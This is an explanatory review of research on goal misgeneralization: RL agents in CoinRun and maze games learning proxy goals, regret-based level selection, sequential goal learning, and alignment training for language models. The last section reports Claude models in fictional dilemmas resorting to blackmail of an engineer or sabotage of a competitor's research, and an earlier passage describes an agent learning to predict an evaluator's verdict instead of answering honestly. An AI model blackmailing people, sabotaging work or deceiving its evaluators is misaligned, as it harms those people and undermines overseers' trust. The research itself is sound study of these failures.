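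*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that learned to find coins in any part of a level after training with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth. By contrast, in a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that heading for the corner first is only a short detour when the cheese is nearby, so training does little to correct it.

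The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to move right. Finding an agent's goal module and freezing it may therefore not work, because two parts of the same network can learn different stand-ins for the same intended goal.

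### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how the goal an agent learns depends on the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do clearly worse on the right one. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose reward only in those levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best agent's.

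Training rarely finds the best agent. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. For example, suppose reaching the cheese in a maze is worth 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this agent, which fails in most mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem doesn't predict how often this will happen, because it doesn't account for which goals a network learns more easily.

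The experiments used three maze games with new levels throughout training.

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

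Below these shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the rival goal in levels where the two goals required different actions. The thresholds differ tenfold between games that look very similar, so the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In the game with the dish, training for substantially longer on the same mixture of levels helped only slightly, much less than improving the mixture.

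Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible in a level. An agent that always heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A method that keeps the highest-regret levels and trains on them again will therefore collect levels that distinguish the intended goal from its rival, even if nobody has identified the rival.

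This method is meant to minimize the agent's regret in the worst mixture of levels. A perfect agent that sees the whole level would have no regret anywhere, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best reward in every mixture, whatever the value of α. In practice, the methods only approximate the ideal, and they can't select a kind of level they never encounter.

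In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also made small edits to levels and used a separate program to calculate the best possible score. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. In a variant where edits could create distinguishing levels, the editing method could succeed even if the original set had none.

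Few real tasks come with a program that calculates the best possible score, so the methods usually have to estimate it from the agent's past successes. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because agents rarely achieve a high score by chance when there are few chests.

One in 100,000 is the share of distinguishing levels among those available to the method, but the agent trained on them much more often than that. The experiment therefore shows that distinguishing levels can be extremely rare in an environment if the training method finds and repeats them. Only repetition of these levels matters here, but it matters a great deal, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn the right goal with almost no practice on them.

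All this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) deals with a case where it may not be. If an evaluator who can make mistakes rewards an agent for honest answers, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of to be honest, even if every verdict during training is correct. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator would be wrong, and in those cases the reward would favour predicting the verdict. Adding more of these cases to training would make matters worse unless someone also corrected the verdicts.

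### Goals learned one after another

When two features of a goal always appear together in training, something other than the training contexts must determine which one the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training agents to move through mazes to reach an object, such as a red cross. The 12 objects combined three colours with four shapes. They trained one agent for each object, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze in at least one stage.

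Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Each attempt took place in a new maze and lasted at most 200 steps, so each stage contained at least 15,000 mazes. That is plenty of variety for learning to navigate, but none of it distinguishes a preference for red things from a preference for crosses.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The tests included a new colour and two new shapes. For each agent, they gave every object a score, the way chess ratings score players. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency.

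Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The values agents learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

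A simple model explains the last effect. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level, say 1, by adding the same amount to each of its features. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.5 each. A black cross is now worth 0.5, so a second stage with a black cross adds only 0.5, and black and cross gain 0.25 each.

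| Feature | Red cross first, then black cross | Red ring first, then black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Black | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the red cross from the first stage is worth 1.25 and the black cross from the second is worth 1, so in this simplified version the agent would prefer its old goal to its latest one. Brown and Young's full model also lets features differ in how fast their values grow, and lets training on one feature affect another. With 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a small effect overall.

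The ranking of features probably won't carry over to other agents. Each agent came from a single training run, and all of them had the same kind of network, which earlier work had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result in another maze. Their agent had trained to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

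An agent can have consistent preferences because it has a single goal or because several learned attractions combine in a regular way. The second description fits these agents better, since adding up a separate value for each feature predicted most of their choices. But Brown and Young inferred these values from behaviour and did not look for them inside the networks.

### Alignment training in language models

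Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to behave ethically, because they can train it on only a few of the situations it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's research. They compared several kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4.

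| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of behaviour. Training on the advice conversations did improve results on an older version of these audits. In those conversations the user has to make the difficult choice, while in the test the model itself has to act, so what the model learned carried over to a very different situation. The advice data contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the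 cases like the test.

One explanation is that a model would behave well in cases like the test whether it had learned to act ethically or only to recognise this kind of trap. Recognising the trap doesn't help a model give advice.

However, the different setting can't be the whole explanation. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour in the test was 19%, even though the conversations dealt with the same dilemmas. Good reasons in the answers mattered as much as the choice of situations. The researchers never varied the number of different dilemmas while holding everything else constant, so we can't tell from these results how many contexts are needed.

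Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to these conversations and made the background instructions more varied. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were no help with them. The good behaviour also depended on surface details, as Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

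Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, and the alignment examples were consistent with both sets. Similarly, the second goal in Brown and Young's mazes did not erase the first.

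Kutasov and colleagues' successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from inside Anthropic, not a measurement, but it came seven months after the work on advice and covers newer models. A trait that appears only in contexts close to its training isn't a general goal, even if the training repeated it many times.
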